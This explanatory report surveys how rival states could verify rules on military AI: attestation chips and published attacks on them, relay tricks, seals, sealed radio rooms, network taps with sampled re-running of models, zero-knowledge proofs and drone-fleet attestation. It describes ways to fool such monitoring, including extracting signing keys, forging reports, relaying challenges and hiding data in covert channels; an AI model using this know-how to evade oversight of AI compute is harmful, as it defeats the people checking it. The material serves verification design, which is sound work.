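Recent attacks on processor attestation have been cheap. In 2025, Battering RAM used a device costing less than 50 euros to take protected data from Intel and AMD servers, and could do so without leaving a trace, according to KU Leuven, which helped develop the attack. WireTap exposed the attestation key of an Intel server processor. TEE.fail extracted keys from newer Intel and AMD processors, including some that were fully updated, for under $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) reported that stolen keys also let unprotected AI workloads pass as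 protected ones on Nvidia hardware. In 2026, researchers used software alone to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of an older AMD generation. That secret was enough to forge reports for any firmware version. AMD has since patched the flaw they exploited.

Intel and AMD regard the physical attacks as out of scope, not as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no fix. AMD added a start-up check against an earlier physical attack, but Sakurai considers it unrealistic in 2026 to wait for robust hardware fixes for the newer ones.

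A stolen key compromises the identity of only one chip. But the verifier can't tell whether a stolen key signed a particular report, as Keysight (2025) pointed out after the WireTap attack. If two states had registered 60 launchers, a cheating state would need 60 keys. It could reuse the same equipment to steal all of them, so the main requirement would be its engineers' time.

The 2025 results concern large server processors, so they don't show that every chip is this weak. A small signing chip that never lets its key leave the silicon would avoid these particular attacks, but it would still face others, such as disturbing its power supply or opening its package. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and the attacks published since then support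 that view.

### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

A cheating state may be able to pass the check without stealing a key, by forwarding the verifier's challenge to another computer. Suppose a launcher's computer runs a banned model, and a second computer in a shed at the base runs the approved one. When the verifying state's nonce reaches the launcher, the crew forwards it to the shed and sends back the reply. That reply contains a genuine measurement, signed by a genuine chip, of the computer in the shed rather than the one in the launcher.

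This is a relay attack. In Sakurai's words, attestation proves "what code is running but not where". In his remedy for companies, the organisation that owns a machine signs a certificate containing the processor's unique number, and the verifier checks that the same number appears in the evidence. This added only about 5 milliseconds to a check in his tests on Intel processors. Intel has a similar scheme. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner.

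Both schemes help an honest owner whose customers worry about impostors, but they don't help against an army that owns both the launcher and the shed, because it would willingly sign for either computer. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a design for checking confidential software, recommends that a neutral party with no incentive to cheat host the machine. A cloud company might do that for an audit, but no neutral party can host a missile launcher.

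Sakurai also describes a scheme that comes closer to what rival states need. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of where each chip is. Several independent organisations run the register, members see the machines in person, and a new entry needs a majority vote. Two states could do something similar by having officers from both sides watch a chip being installed in launcher 17 and record the chip's number.

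Inspectors have other ways to make sure that the intended device is answering. Laeuchli and Trujillo-Rasua list visual inspection, signal jamming, timing and device fingerprints among the methods that attestation protocols use. Jamming works if an inspector stands beside the launcher and can see that no cable leads away from it. Timing is less useful for ordinary signatures. A radio signal can reach a computer 150 kilometres away and return in one millisecond, so if the time needed to sign varies by that much, a relay up to that distance could go undetected.

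### Seals, enclosures and fingerprints

Once the officers have recorded the chip in launcher 17, something has to keep it there. A seal can show that someone has opened the case, but only when an inspector checks it. A broken seal on a combat vehicle may also have an innocent explanation, such as an urgent repair.

An enclosure can be built to respond to tampering without waiting for an inspector's visit. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor attached to an AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if it detects an intrusion. They estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test and could then be fitted to existing chips. That estimate was for data centres, whereas a launcher bounces over rough ground and may be hit by shell fragments, which could cause false alarms. If one enclosure in 1,000 gave a false alarm each month, an army with 5,000 of them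 would lose about five working computers a month, possibly during a battle.

Philippe and d'Errico emphasise another drawback of enclosures. A closed case keeps attackers out, but it also prevents legitimate inspectors from seeing what happens inside and what the device sends out.

One proposal relies on a physical unclonable function, an object whose random structure is so complex that nobody can copy it or predict how it will respond to a test. The proposed example is a neutron detector made from a small vial of gel, which contains thousands of tiny liquid drops and millions of still smaller spheres. A laser shone through the gel produces a pattern that depends on where every particle sits. The inspector records the patterns for a secret list of laser positions and angles, then takes the vial to the inspected state's site. A neutron of high enough energy turns a drop into a bubble and permanently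 changes the patterns.

Each vial has about 2.5 × 10^16 distinguishable laser settings, so recording them all at one per nanosecond would take most of a year. The host can supply the laser and camera, because false readings would not match the inspector's list. The host can also cut open a random selection of vials to check for anything hidden.

The vial only detects neutrons, but a similar material might make a good seal for a computer. If the two sides poured a resin full of random particles over the signing chip and its connections, nobody could remove the chip without disturbing the pattern of particles. The resin would have to survive heat and vibration for years, and someone would still have to read the pattern from time to time.

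### A sealed room that answers by radio

Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, turned an entire room into a physical unclonable function. They were mainly thinking of nuclear warheads in storage, where a state might want to prove, without regularly admitting inspectors, that it had moved nothing.

The test room was a steel container 6 metres long and just over 2 metres wide and high, with empty steel drums inside. One antenna sent out radio waves at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 GHz. Another measured how strongly each frequency arrived after bouncing around the container. Twenty small motorised aluminium mirrors changed the echoes. Each mirror had 200 positions, which gives 200^20, or about 10^46, combinations.

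An inspection would work like this:

1. The inspector visits once and installs the equipment, and the two sides seal the room.
2. The inspector measures the room's response to many random mirror settings and keeps the list secret.
3. Back home, the inspector sends the host one setting at a time, perhaps every minute. The host has to turn the mirrors and return the new measurement quickly.
4. The inspector accepts a response that is close enough to the recorded one and never uses that setting again.

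The inspector can also send settings that are not on the list, because the host can't tell which answers the inspector is able to check. Without these decoys, one query a minute for a year would require 525,600 recorded responses. The inspector could collect them in about two and a half days at the experiment's speed of 0.4 seconds each.

Tobisch and colleagues measured the container for four weeks. Measurements of the same setting differed much less than measurements of different settings. Moving one drum by about a millimetre detectably changed the response, and moving it 7.5 millimetres changed the response as much as removing the drum.

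The study also covers two ways a host might fake the answers. The first is to record every response in advance. A mirror has to turn about 44 degrees to make a reliably detectable difference, so each one has only about eight useful positions, but twenty mirrors give 8^20 combinations, and measuring them all would take more than ten billion years. The second is to fully simulate the radio waves, which would require solving for about a trillion unknowns within seconds, roughly 1,000 times more than in the biggest such simulations on supercomputers at the time.

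Machine learning was the more realistic threat. Tobisch and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the responses, and with about a million examples it could not fool the inspector when the room had 16 to 20 mirrors. But its errors shrank steadily with more examples. They estimated that 11 million would be enough to fool the inspector in a room with 20 mirrors, and that a host could collect those in about eight weeks of continuous measurement. A room that has to stay sealed for years would therefore need more mirrors. They also assumed that better networks would reduce the number of examples needed only by a constant factor. Someone should retest that assumption with the AI of 2026.

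This method is attractive because it does not require the host's sensors to be tamper-resistant or the communication channel to be secure. For AI systems, it could show that nobody had opened or replaced the computers in a sealed store, such as a depot of spare launchers. The inspector's messages would go only to the mirrors, so the military computers could stay isolated.

It would not suit a command post, where people move around all day, and it can't follow a vehicle out of the depot. It also detects only movement, so if a network cable runs into the room, the owner can load a different model without moving anything.

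### Checking certificates without a connection

A verifier can check a chain of certificates offline if it has the manufacturer's root certificate, the intermediate certificate and the certificate for each chip. These fit easily on a disc, and the states could exchange them when they register the weapons. This would also be more discreet than requesting them later, because a request to AMD's server identifies both the chip and its firmware version.

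AMD's chip keys change with the firmware, so every firmware update requires a new certificate. The verifier also needs an up-to-date revocation list, the manufacturer's list of certificates it has withdrawn.

Behind an air gap, the list of revoked certificates goes out of date. Suppose a key becomes public on 3 June, the manufacturer revokes the key's certificate on 20 June and a courier brings the new list on 1 July. The isolated computer would accept reports forged with that key for four weeks. The verifying state can shorten the delay after revocation by sending the list in through a data diode every day, but it can't make the manufacturer revoke the certificate sooner, and Sakurai warns that manufacturers may take time to act on a reported compromise.

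Revoking a key also casts doubt on logs it signed earlier, because anyone with a stolen key can sign backdated entries. If a submarine returns in August with a log signed by a key that the manufacturer revoked in June, even the entries from May are suspect.

Revocation also depends on someone reporting the theft. Sakurai's design lets the organisation that owns a machine revoke its certificate without waiting for the manufacturer, which makes sense for a bank whose server has been stolen. A state that extracts keys from its own chips to cheat will not report it, so those keys will never appear on a revocation list.

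When a flaw affects a whole generation of chips, revoking their keys could disrupt the agreement. Every weapon with those chips would fail its checks on the same day, even if it ran the declared software, and replacing the chips might take years. Both governments would be tempted to keep accepting keys they knew were unsafe.

### Weapons that resist examination

Armed forces expect to lose equipment to the enemy, so they build it to be hard to study. The US term for this is anti-tamper. The Department of Defense directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015, last amended December 2020) makes it policy to deter, impede, detect and respond to attempts to exploit a weapon's critical information. Its aims include preventing an adversary from developing countermeasures or altering a system after reverse engineering it. In the department's *What Is Anti Tamper*, "respond" means an action or penalty that follows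 when the system detects tampering.

The reference site AcqNotes describes anti-tamper as also covering systems "no longer within U.S. control", which would include captured ones.

To be sure that the attested processor controls the launcher, an inspector would want to open the case, trace the wiring and perhaps X-ray the boards. This might trigger the launcher's anti-tamper protection against enemies and erase its software. The owner could switch the protection off for the visit, but an inspector who learned how the case detects drilling would also learn something about how to open a captured launcher.

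Capture also threatens the evidence, because an enemy that extracts the key from a seized drone can sign reports in that drone's name. Some fleet designs detect a seized drone by its absence. The owner could ask for the key to be revoked, but that would tell its rival that the drone was missing.

The two goals partly overlap, since anti-tamper is also meant to prevent alteration, which a verifier wants. But an attestation chip has to stop its owner from tampering too, whereas ordinary anti-tamper only has to stop everyone else.

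Arms exports provide a precedent for that. The 2015 directive applies to weapons that the United States sells abroad, where the protection has to work against a customer who owns the weapon and can keep it for decades. DSCA's *Releasability Policy*, part of the US manual on security assistance, requires written approval of anti-tamper plans before such a transfer. Many governments therefore already operate weapons with parts they are not supposed to open. They accept this from a supplier they have chosen, but would be much more reluctant to accept it from the country they are preparing to fight.

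A partial solution is to put the signing chip outside the secret part of the weapon and publish its design, so that inspectors can examine it as closely as they like. But the chip still has to measure a processor inside the secret part, and inspectors most need to see the connection between the two. They could check the computer and its wiring at the factory, before the owner adds any secret components, and both sides could then seal the case. Every later repair inside the case would require another visit from the inspectors.

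### Better chips, or less reliance on them

The states could improve the hardware by agreeing on an open design for a signing chip, having it made under joint supervision and dismantling a random sample. If a factory delivered 1,000 chips of which 20 were rigged, dismantling 100 would give about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. Sampling guards against a dishonest factory, but it can't protect the other 900 chips from tampering by an owner who then has them for ten years. Their protection depends on the enclosure and the silicon, and no test can show that a rival's laboratory will never find a way to defeat them.

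The alternative is a check that doesn't need a chip both sides trust, which suits data centres better than weapons. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Tobisch and colleagues' container follows the same principle, replacing the trusted sensor with a single visit by an inspector and the physics of radio waves. Inspectors can't regularly access a moving launcher, and it can't be kept in a sealed room, so for weapons in the field the states would probably have to use the best chip available and assume that its owner could defeat it with enough effort.

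Such a chip would still make cheating harder to hide, because more people would have to know about it. An officer can load a banned model onto a system without the chip and tell nobody. A state that wants to cheat across a whole fleet fitted with the chips needs a laboratory, a team to extract or duplicate the keys, and crews who know that their reports are false. Any of these people might reveal the cheating, and Scher and Thiergart regard interviews and whistleblower programmes as among the more promising ways to verify an agreement on AI.

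## How could an air-gapped data centre be checked?

Many of the AI models that armed forces use for planning, intelligence and command run in fixed buildings, which have mains power, room for extra equipment and a permanent address. The two states can therefore rely less on chips and more on guards, cables and repeated visits.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the working paper mentioned earlier for its signed hashes, gives the most detailed design for such a check. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote it for AI data centres covered by an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China. Equipment at the edge of the data centre would record everything that enters and leaves the AI servers, and the two states would later check whether the declared model accounts for that traffic. The design therefore doesn't rely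 on chips to report what they are running. The paper is a draft open to corrections, and nobody has built the whole system.

### Recording the traffic

The design puts a boundary around a group of AI servers, perhaps a few hundred chips, that can communicate with the outside only over a few optical fibres. Each fibre has a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic. If an officer outside the boundary asks a planning model on these servers how to resupply a brigade, the taps copy both the question and the answer.

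1. The request goes in over the fibre and the answer comes out. The tap copies both as part of a stream of bytes, without interpreting them.
2. The tap hashes the stream in small groups of packets.
3. The hashes leave over a fibre that splits in two, so both states receive the same hashes and note when they arrived.
4. The inspected state recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
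5. The inspected state stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which requests and files.

From then on, the inspected state cannot rewrite the answer without contradicting a hash that its rival already holds.

The tap belongs to the verifying state and reads secret traffic inside the inspected state's building, so the inspected state needs firm control over what the tap sends. The tap's circuits are fixed and run no software. It doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could hide a message. Its output passes through an optical splitter. This can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. The inspected state also converts the tap's light signal into an electrical one and back into light, then sends it on in batches or at random moments. This removes any message hidden in the light or its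 timing. A second splitter returns a copy to the tap, so the verifying state can check that the inspected state forwarded the hashes unchanged.

### Checking a sample in a sealed room

Cankaya separates recording evidence from evaluating it. The recording equipment has to handle all the traffic at full speed, so it must be simple enough to inspect. Evaluation requires powerful, complicated computers, but it covers only a small sample and can be done later. This would suit an air-gapped site especially well, because a courier could bring in the list of records to check weeks later.

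Evaluation takes place in an isolated room inside the data centre, so secret data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. The inspected state, the verifying state and a third party each supply a set of computers for the room, with different hardware and software. A check then runs like this:

1. The verifying state picks some of the hashes at random and sends in the list over a one-way light link.
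2. The inspected state supplies the traffic behind those hashes, along with the model and its settings.
3. Each set of computers confirms that the traffic matches the hashes.
4. Each set runs the model again on the same input and compares the result with the recorded answer.
5. Each set checks that the model was an approved one and that its use broke no rule.
6. If all three sets agree, a short verdict in a fixed format goes to both states.

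The verifying state chooses its sample only after it has the hashes. If the inspected state knew the sample in advance, it could keep those records accurate and falsify the rest.

Rerunning a large model takes AI chips that are too complex for either state to trust fully. Each state therefore uses a small, simple computer to control them. This computer gives the chips the input but not the recorded answer, so a rigged chip can't copy the answer it is supposed to confirm.

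A missing record, or one that doesn't match its hash, counts as a failed check. A different answer on the second run is harder to interpret, since the cause could be a false declaration, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If the three sets of computers disagree, no verdict leaves the room and an investigation begins. A computer could be rigged to cause such a disagreement, which would send its owner one bit of information. The states would have to agree in advance how many of these faults to tolerate.

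### How many records to check

Suppose 1 record in 1,000 is false, perhaps because an unapproved model wrote the answer. A randomly chosen record is then genuine with probability 0.999, and the chance that a sample of 3,000 includes at least one false record is

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95

With 300 checks the chance is only about 26 percent, and with 10,000 it is 99.995 percent. These figures hardly depend on the total number of records, so a sample of 3,000 works about as well for a billion records as for a million. This makes the method practical for a large commercial data centre.

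Random sampling is less efficient at a small military site. If a planning staff produces 2,000 records in a month and two are false, the verifying state has to check 1,553 records to have a 95 percent chance of finding a false one.

Sampling can also show only that the share of false records is small, and in a command centre one false record could matter more than all the others. If an unapproved model chose a single target and that answer was one record among 10 million, a sample of 3,000 would have a 0.03 percent chance of including it. The states could agree to check every record that the manifest labels as a strike recommendation and sample the rest for false labels. That would catch habitual mislabelling but would probably miss an isolated case.

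### Running a model again exactly

The second run has to give the same answer as the first, which is hard to ensure because AI chips round off numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can change the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the chip rounds the 1 away. Subtracting the 100 million first and then adding 1 gives 1. A language model adds up huge quantities of numbers for every word, in an order that depends on the equipment and on how many requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change one word, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

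An honest site could therefore fail the check. If the states accept small differences, a dishonest site can send a hidden message past the tap by choosing between acceptable answers.

Cankaya proposes recording everything that affects the rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model is divided among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests processed together at each step. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and it is a single whole number. With this information, software can imitate the original chip's arithmetic on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, using software not yet optimised for speed. Other researchers have developed DiFR, a statistical test that allows for small differences and estimates whether the claimed model produced the text.

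Secret inputs cause a different problem. To repeat an intelligence summary, the room needs every document the model read, which might include a report from a spy that the verifying state's own computers then have to process. The inspected state also has to keep these documents for as long as its rival may ask to check them, even if its own rules require it to destroy them sooner.

Many models also query databases while they work, and a database may later give a different answer to the same query. If the database is outside the boundary, the tap will have recorded its reply, but if it is inside, only the inspected state has a record. Harack, Trager and colleagues warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a model's use of outside tools such as the internet may create problems that this kind of checking cannot solve.

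### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspected state could show its rival that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, it could prove that a model produced a particular output from a particular input, and that all three match given hashes. The verifying state could check the proof at home, on computers that never handle the secret input. Cankaya treats such proofs as a possible replacement for the sealed room once they are practical.

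These proofs have required a lot of computation. An early system called ZKML took about an hour to prove one run of a model with 81 million parameters, using 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory. In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) in 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would keep 28 such chips busy for a day. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take about ten times as much computation, so the same sample would need about 280 chips. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the model sizes tested with zkLLM, but newer chips should also be faster than the A100. Proving a random sample of answers therefore looks affordable for a government, but proving every answer does not.

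These systems prove calculations with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions, so the proven answer may differ slightly from the one the tap recorded. Nobody has yet worked out how to reproduce the chip's exact rounding inside a proof. ZKML and zkLLM hide a model's weights but not its architecture, such as the number of layers, which an armed force may want to keep secret. Researchers have hidden the architecture too, but for a type of network used mainly on images.

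A zero-knowledge proof also can't show that the hashes came from the site's real traffic. The verifying state would therefore still need its taps in the building, although it would no longer need its computers in the sealed room.

### What each side has to trust

In this design, neither state has to trust a chip made by the other. Each state trusts its own small computers, and both trust the splitters and one-way links, which either can take apart. Cankaya thinks researchers should largely give up on building complex chips that two rivals can both trust. Cankaya says nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

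Both also depend on physical security. Someone has to constantly watch the cables, the outer perimeter and everyone who enters. The verifying state has to believe that no data bypasses the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such leaks below kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. That limit would prevent large-scale secret use of a commercial data centre.

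It would not be strict enough for a command centre, because the most dangerous output of a military model may be very short. A leak of 1,000 bits per second can carry about 125 characters of text each second, or 37 of the 100-metre map positions described earlier.

The design also depends on a cheating state wanting to avoid detection. Such a state is deterred if the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, is greater than the gain from cheating. This is a reasonable assumption in peacetime, but a state that expects war soon may not care if its rival discovers the cheating after the war has started.

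Cankaya leaves several questions for later, including how to install the equipment securely, where the verifying state's end of the link should be, and what an investigation would involve after a failed check. The taps also can't detect an undeclared data centre, so the problem of the second computer remains.

### Hidden sites and small ones

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include hidden computing in their framework. They divide the task into showing that declared computing follows the rules and showing that no large undeclared computing exists. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

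- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three could start soonest, but it is unclear how well they would work. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location of random samples of chips throughout their lives. Both methods work best for detecting large projects. Nvidia sells a rack of 72 AI chips, which may be enough to run a capable planning model for a small staff, and a few missing racks would be easy to overlook among millions of chips.

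Baker and colleagues study only computing that uses thousands of high-end chips for months. They include limits on military models among the rules that states might verify, but note that narrow military uses may need only small-scale AI. Taps and chip features might still work for small deployments of advanced models. Power sensors probably wouldn't, because a small secret job could fit within their margin of error. Whistleblowers would also be less reliable, because few people need to know about a small system. At least for a single classified site, this weakens the earlier argument that cheating would involve too many people to stay secret.

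Scher and Thiergart focus more on training than on the use of finished models. They would consider exempting sites with few chips, but warn that a state could link several clusters of about 5,000 chips for one large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites too. One of their more promising methods limits how fast data can move in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The limit makes it impractical for the group to join a large training run, but the group can still generate text, so the method would not help enforce a rule about which model advises a commander.

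### Proposals for military computing

Harack and colleagues address military AI most directly, because they assume that a future treaty might have to cover armed forces and intelligence agencies. They conclude that states could verify compliance with rules for computing in data centres within a few years. An emergency programme for a few important sites might take about a year, while a more robust system covering more computing might take one to three years of intense work. They are much less hopeful about weapons and other mobile devices.

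One proposal is to send encrypted records to a neutral data centre that both states had built and inspected. Cankaya's sealed room seems better for military secrets, because the records never leave the building. But the inspected state would have to accept its rival's computers on site, which the neutral data centre would avoid.

Harack and colleagues also consider using the confidential computing features already built into some AI chips, which are similar to AMD's SEV-SNP. This would be quicker than introducing a new system of taps. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, and the cheap attacks on Intel and AMD processors described earlier support this doubt.

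For military computers whose location must stay secret, Harack and colleagues suggest putting a small data centre in a standard shipping container. Both states would inspect the hardware and seal the container, and the owner could then move it anywhere. The data centre would report through the owner's network, which would hide its location.

The container's sensors could still reveal its location. A rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and note exactly when each container registered it. With a few such events in different places, the rival could locate every container. Shielding and less precise sensors would reduce the risk. A container that needed internal repairs would have to go back to the inspectors. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative, and they are unsure whether armed forces would accept a record of every byte.

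For now, they advise states to keep AI data centres away from advanced weapons and other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can later visit the centres without seeing that equipment.

### Would a classified site allow it?

None of this work includes a trial at a classified site, so any claim about whether the design would work there is an inference. In some ways such a site suits the design better than a commercial data centre, because it already has guards, strict rules on devices and often shielding against stray radio signals. But the inspected state controls all of these and designed them to keep foreign governments out.

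The first difficulty is that a rival's inspectors would not get the security clearance that everyone who works in such a building normally has. If the inspectors watched the entrance, they would learn who worked there and when the staff stayed late. Cankaya also wants the verifying state to install sensors that listen for suspicious radio signals and sounds. The sensors would send only an alarm, but the officers inside would see them as a rival's microphones.

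Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the verifying state provides and guards the computers in an inner room. The inspected state controls the outer room around it, blocks radio signals with a metal cage if necessary, supervises the operators and checks that they take no unauthorised data out. This could work for the sealed evaluation room, but not for the taps, which have to sit on the cables of the secret network.

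The second difficulty is installing foreign equipment. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 705 sets the security standards for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Cankaya cites it as an established standard for keeping information inside a room, but finds that existing products for this purpose are too slow and costly to make for mass use. Cost would matter less for a few classified buildings, but permission would be harder to get because these rooms are meant to exclude devices like a rival's tap. A government would probably need a special legal exception to install one.

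Equipment that has handled secret data also normally becomes classified. The verifying state might never get its tap back, so it could not take it home to look for tampering. The splitters are easier to check, because a piece of glass stores no data and either side could take it to a laboratory at any time. The states could agree to take apart some of the taps and computers on site, with both sides present, and then destroy them.

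The third difficulty is the review of outgoing data. An officer who releases data from a classified network has to check that it contains no secrets, but can't do this by reading a hash. The officer could recompute the hash to confirm that it came from the recorded traffic. The hash might still count as secret itself, because someone could guess a short routine message and check the guess against it. The site could make guessing harder by adding random filler to the traffic, but it would have to generate the filler from a secret number fixed in advance. Otherwise the filler could become a hidden channel.

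The number of hashes is also revealing, because a planning staff sends more requests before an operation. The tap could combine each day's hashes into a Merkle tree of fixed size, leaving unused places empty, and send out only the root. The officer would then review one 32-byte value each day, however many requests the staff had sent.

The verdicts need similar limits. If the verifying state could ask a different yes-or-no question about each of 3,000 records, the answers could carry 3,000 bits, enough to reveal 111 map positions. The inspected state should therefore approve the checking program in advance and allow only one verdict for the whole sample.

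With these changes, the design could work for a separate building that contains only AI servers, with officers at terminals elsewhere and taps on the fibres connecting the terminals to the servers. A logistics or planning model could run there. The design would fit poorly in a command bunker where servers, officers and secret papers share a few rooms, because inspectors could hardly guard the cables without also seeing the papers.

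## How could drones and vehicles in the field be checked?

The data-centre design needs guarded cables, room for a rival's equipment and a courier who can return a month later. A drone has none of these and may last only a few days. A state that wants to check drones therefore has to take fewer measurements and choose them carefully.

### Choosing what to measure

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests a way to check a drone without reading all of its software. A drone is a set of subsystems, such as navigation, communications, fuel management and weapon release, and only some of them matter to a given rule. Without this approach, inspectors who want to know whether AI can fire the drone's weapon would seem to need all of its software, because any unread part could hide a program that does so. Armed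 forces are unlikely to allow that much access, and inspectors might not understand what they read.

Suppose the rule is that a human must authorise every use of force. The two states would open the weapon-release subsystem to inspection, as a "verification zone". Everything secret, including the operating system, stays closed in "quarantine zones", and inspectors assume that these contain AI. The inspection of an armed drone then has three steps:

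1. The inspector checks that the weapon-release subsystem contains no AI.
2. The inspector traces every wire and data link that could carry an instruction into it.
3. If an instruction could come from a quarantine zone, the drone fails. If instructions come only from open subsystems that contain no AI, it passes.

The zones usually need some connection, so Mittelsteadt proposes a checkpoint program to filter the instructions that pass between them. It could let a navigation AI send target coordinates to the weapon but block any command to fire that did not come from a human. The program could be short enough for an inspector to understand.

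This would make attestation much easier. The measurement would cover a short program that rarely changes, and the rival would need a copy of that program but not of the AI model. Without a copy of the model, the rival couldn't privately test decoys on it.

Inspectors hash the open code at the first inspection, keep the hash, and hash the code again at later inspections. Mittelsteadt also imagines a "hashing device" on the drone that occasionally hashes the code and broadcasts the result to an observer, though he admits this would be somewhat invasive. Because the broadcast is one-way, it would also need some proof of when the hash was made, and a vehicle keeping radio silence couldn't send it.

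He also worries that the subsystems of existing weapons may be too interconnected to divide this way, so the states might have to wait for new designs. A checkpoint could also slow the weapon down, and showing any code to a rival helps the rival's hackers. He thinks patience is reasonable, since the United States was still carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention more than twenty years after joining it.

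Some evidence suggests that small drones can have software this orderly. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) describes HACMS, a research programme that used formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) to build a secure experimental drone with attestation.

Attack drones that crash into their targets are a harder case, because steering them is the use of force. If an AI model steers the drone for the last kilometre after the radio link fails, a checkpoint has no separate firing command to block. The states could open the flight controller to inspection, but the drone would fail that inspection because the controller takes instructions from the model. A checkpoint that let the model steer only towards the target a human had chosen would have to recognise that target in the camera image, which is the same task the model performs. The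 zones therefore suit ground launchers and drones that release a bomb or missile much better than the cheap attack drones common in Ukraine.

### AI chips and stray radio waves

Inspectors could also look for an AI chip instead of reading the software. In 2021 Mittelsteadt expected that within five years most devices with built-in AI would be recognisable by their chips. He thought large drones and autonomous vehicles would probably need such chips to react fast enough, but warned that small drones might manage with ordinary processors.

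Since then, cheap drones have begun to carry AI hardware, such as the Jetson processors and $300 guidance modules in Steckler's account of Ukraine. Looking for an AI chip is therefore a weak test of whether AI controls the weapon, because a drone may use the chip only to navigate without GPS, and an ordinary processor can run a small model. The check is still useful inside the weapon-release subsystem, which has no obvious need for an AI chip.

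Another of Mittelsteadt's ideas uses the faint radio waves that unshielded electronics give off as they process code. A sensor fitted to the drone after an inspection would learn its normal patterns and alert inspectors if it picked up an unfamiliar one, without ever reading the code. He cites work funded by the US defence research agency DARPA in which a similar method detected malware more than 99 percent of the time.

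The rate of false alarms matters just as much. If each sensor makes one judgement a minute and is wrong once in 10,000 times, 60 launchers will produce almost nine false alarms a day. The rate would probably be higher on a battlefield, since Mittelsteadt expects radar jammers, power lines and ageing chips to change the patterns. The sensor might also miss retraining, the most important change. A retrained model of the same design does the same calculations with different numbers, so its pattern may be almost identical to the approved model's.

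### Drones that check their neighbours

Most drones can't reach a distant verifier, but they can often reach each other. In group attestation, each device checks its neighbours, and the results pass from device to device to a collector. Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, in *SEDA* (2015), presented what they believe was the first such design. It works like this:

1. Before deployment, the operator gives each device a key and a certificate stating the hash of its approved software.
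2. Neighbouring devices exchange certificates and agree on a shared secret key.
3. The verifier sends a nonce to any one device. That device starts a request that spreads from neighbour to neighbour, and the paths it takes form a tree.
4. Each device measures its own software and reports to the device above it in the tree, which compares the measurement with the certificate.
5. Each device adds up how many devices below it took part and how many passed. The first device signs the totals and sends them to the verifier.

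For a fleet of 440 drones, the verifier learns only that all 440 took part and passed. This would suit a secretive owner, because the verifier doesn't need to know the drones' types, software versions or positions in the network.

Asokan, Brasser and colleagues simulated groups of 10 to 1,000,000 devices. In tree-shaped networks, the time needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of devices. *SEDAT* (2021), a later paper on attestation, says that SEDA can check a million devices in seconds, but this depends on the chip. By SEDA's formula, if each device passes the request to two others, the cryptography for a million devices takes about half a second on a 24 MHz chip. On an 8 MHz chip it takes about 67 seconds, including 57 for a single signature. Radio delays and hashing each device's software add to these times.

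SEDA assumes that the network stays connected and keeps its shape during the check, so it suits drones flying in formation. *PADS* (2018), a paper on fast-changing groups, points out that several later designs are limited by the same assumption. Carpent and colleagues suggest that self-measurement, the method behind their offline log, could replace measurement on demand in fast-changing groups.

*Advanced Remote Attestation Protocols for Embedded Systems* (Kohnhäuser, 2019) describes SALAD, a design for checking devices that move independently, without arranging them in a tree. When two devices come within range, they check each other and swap all the proofs they have collected so far. The results spread from device to device, so the operator can eventually collect them from any device.

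Kohnhäuser simulated 3,000 devices moving at 10 to 20 metres per second in a 5-by-5-kilometre area, with a radio range of 50 metres. With compact proofs, every device had the complete result within 10 to 20 minutes, and confirming a majority of the fleet took less than a third of that time. One compact format uses only 20 bits per proof, so a forger's guess succeeds about once in a million tries.

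The simulated devices each had 30 KB of software, far less than a drone with an image-recognition model would have. The simulation was based on a low-cost chip that hashed 32 KB in 40 milliseconds, so the chip would need about a minute to hash a 50 MB model. Most of this research has used simulations and laboratory boards, and the 2026 drone survey still lists lightweight attestation for fleets as future research.

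### When a drone goes missing

SEDA counts a device that doesn't respond as compromised. This is sensible in a factory, where a silent machine needs attention anyway. Kohnhäuser notes that a verifier can't tell a compromised device from an absent one, because a compromised device can also stay silent.

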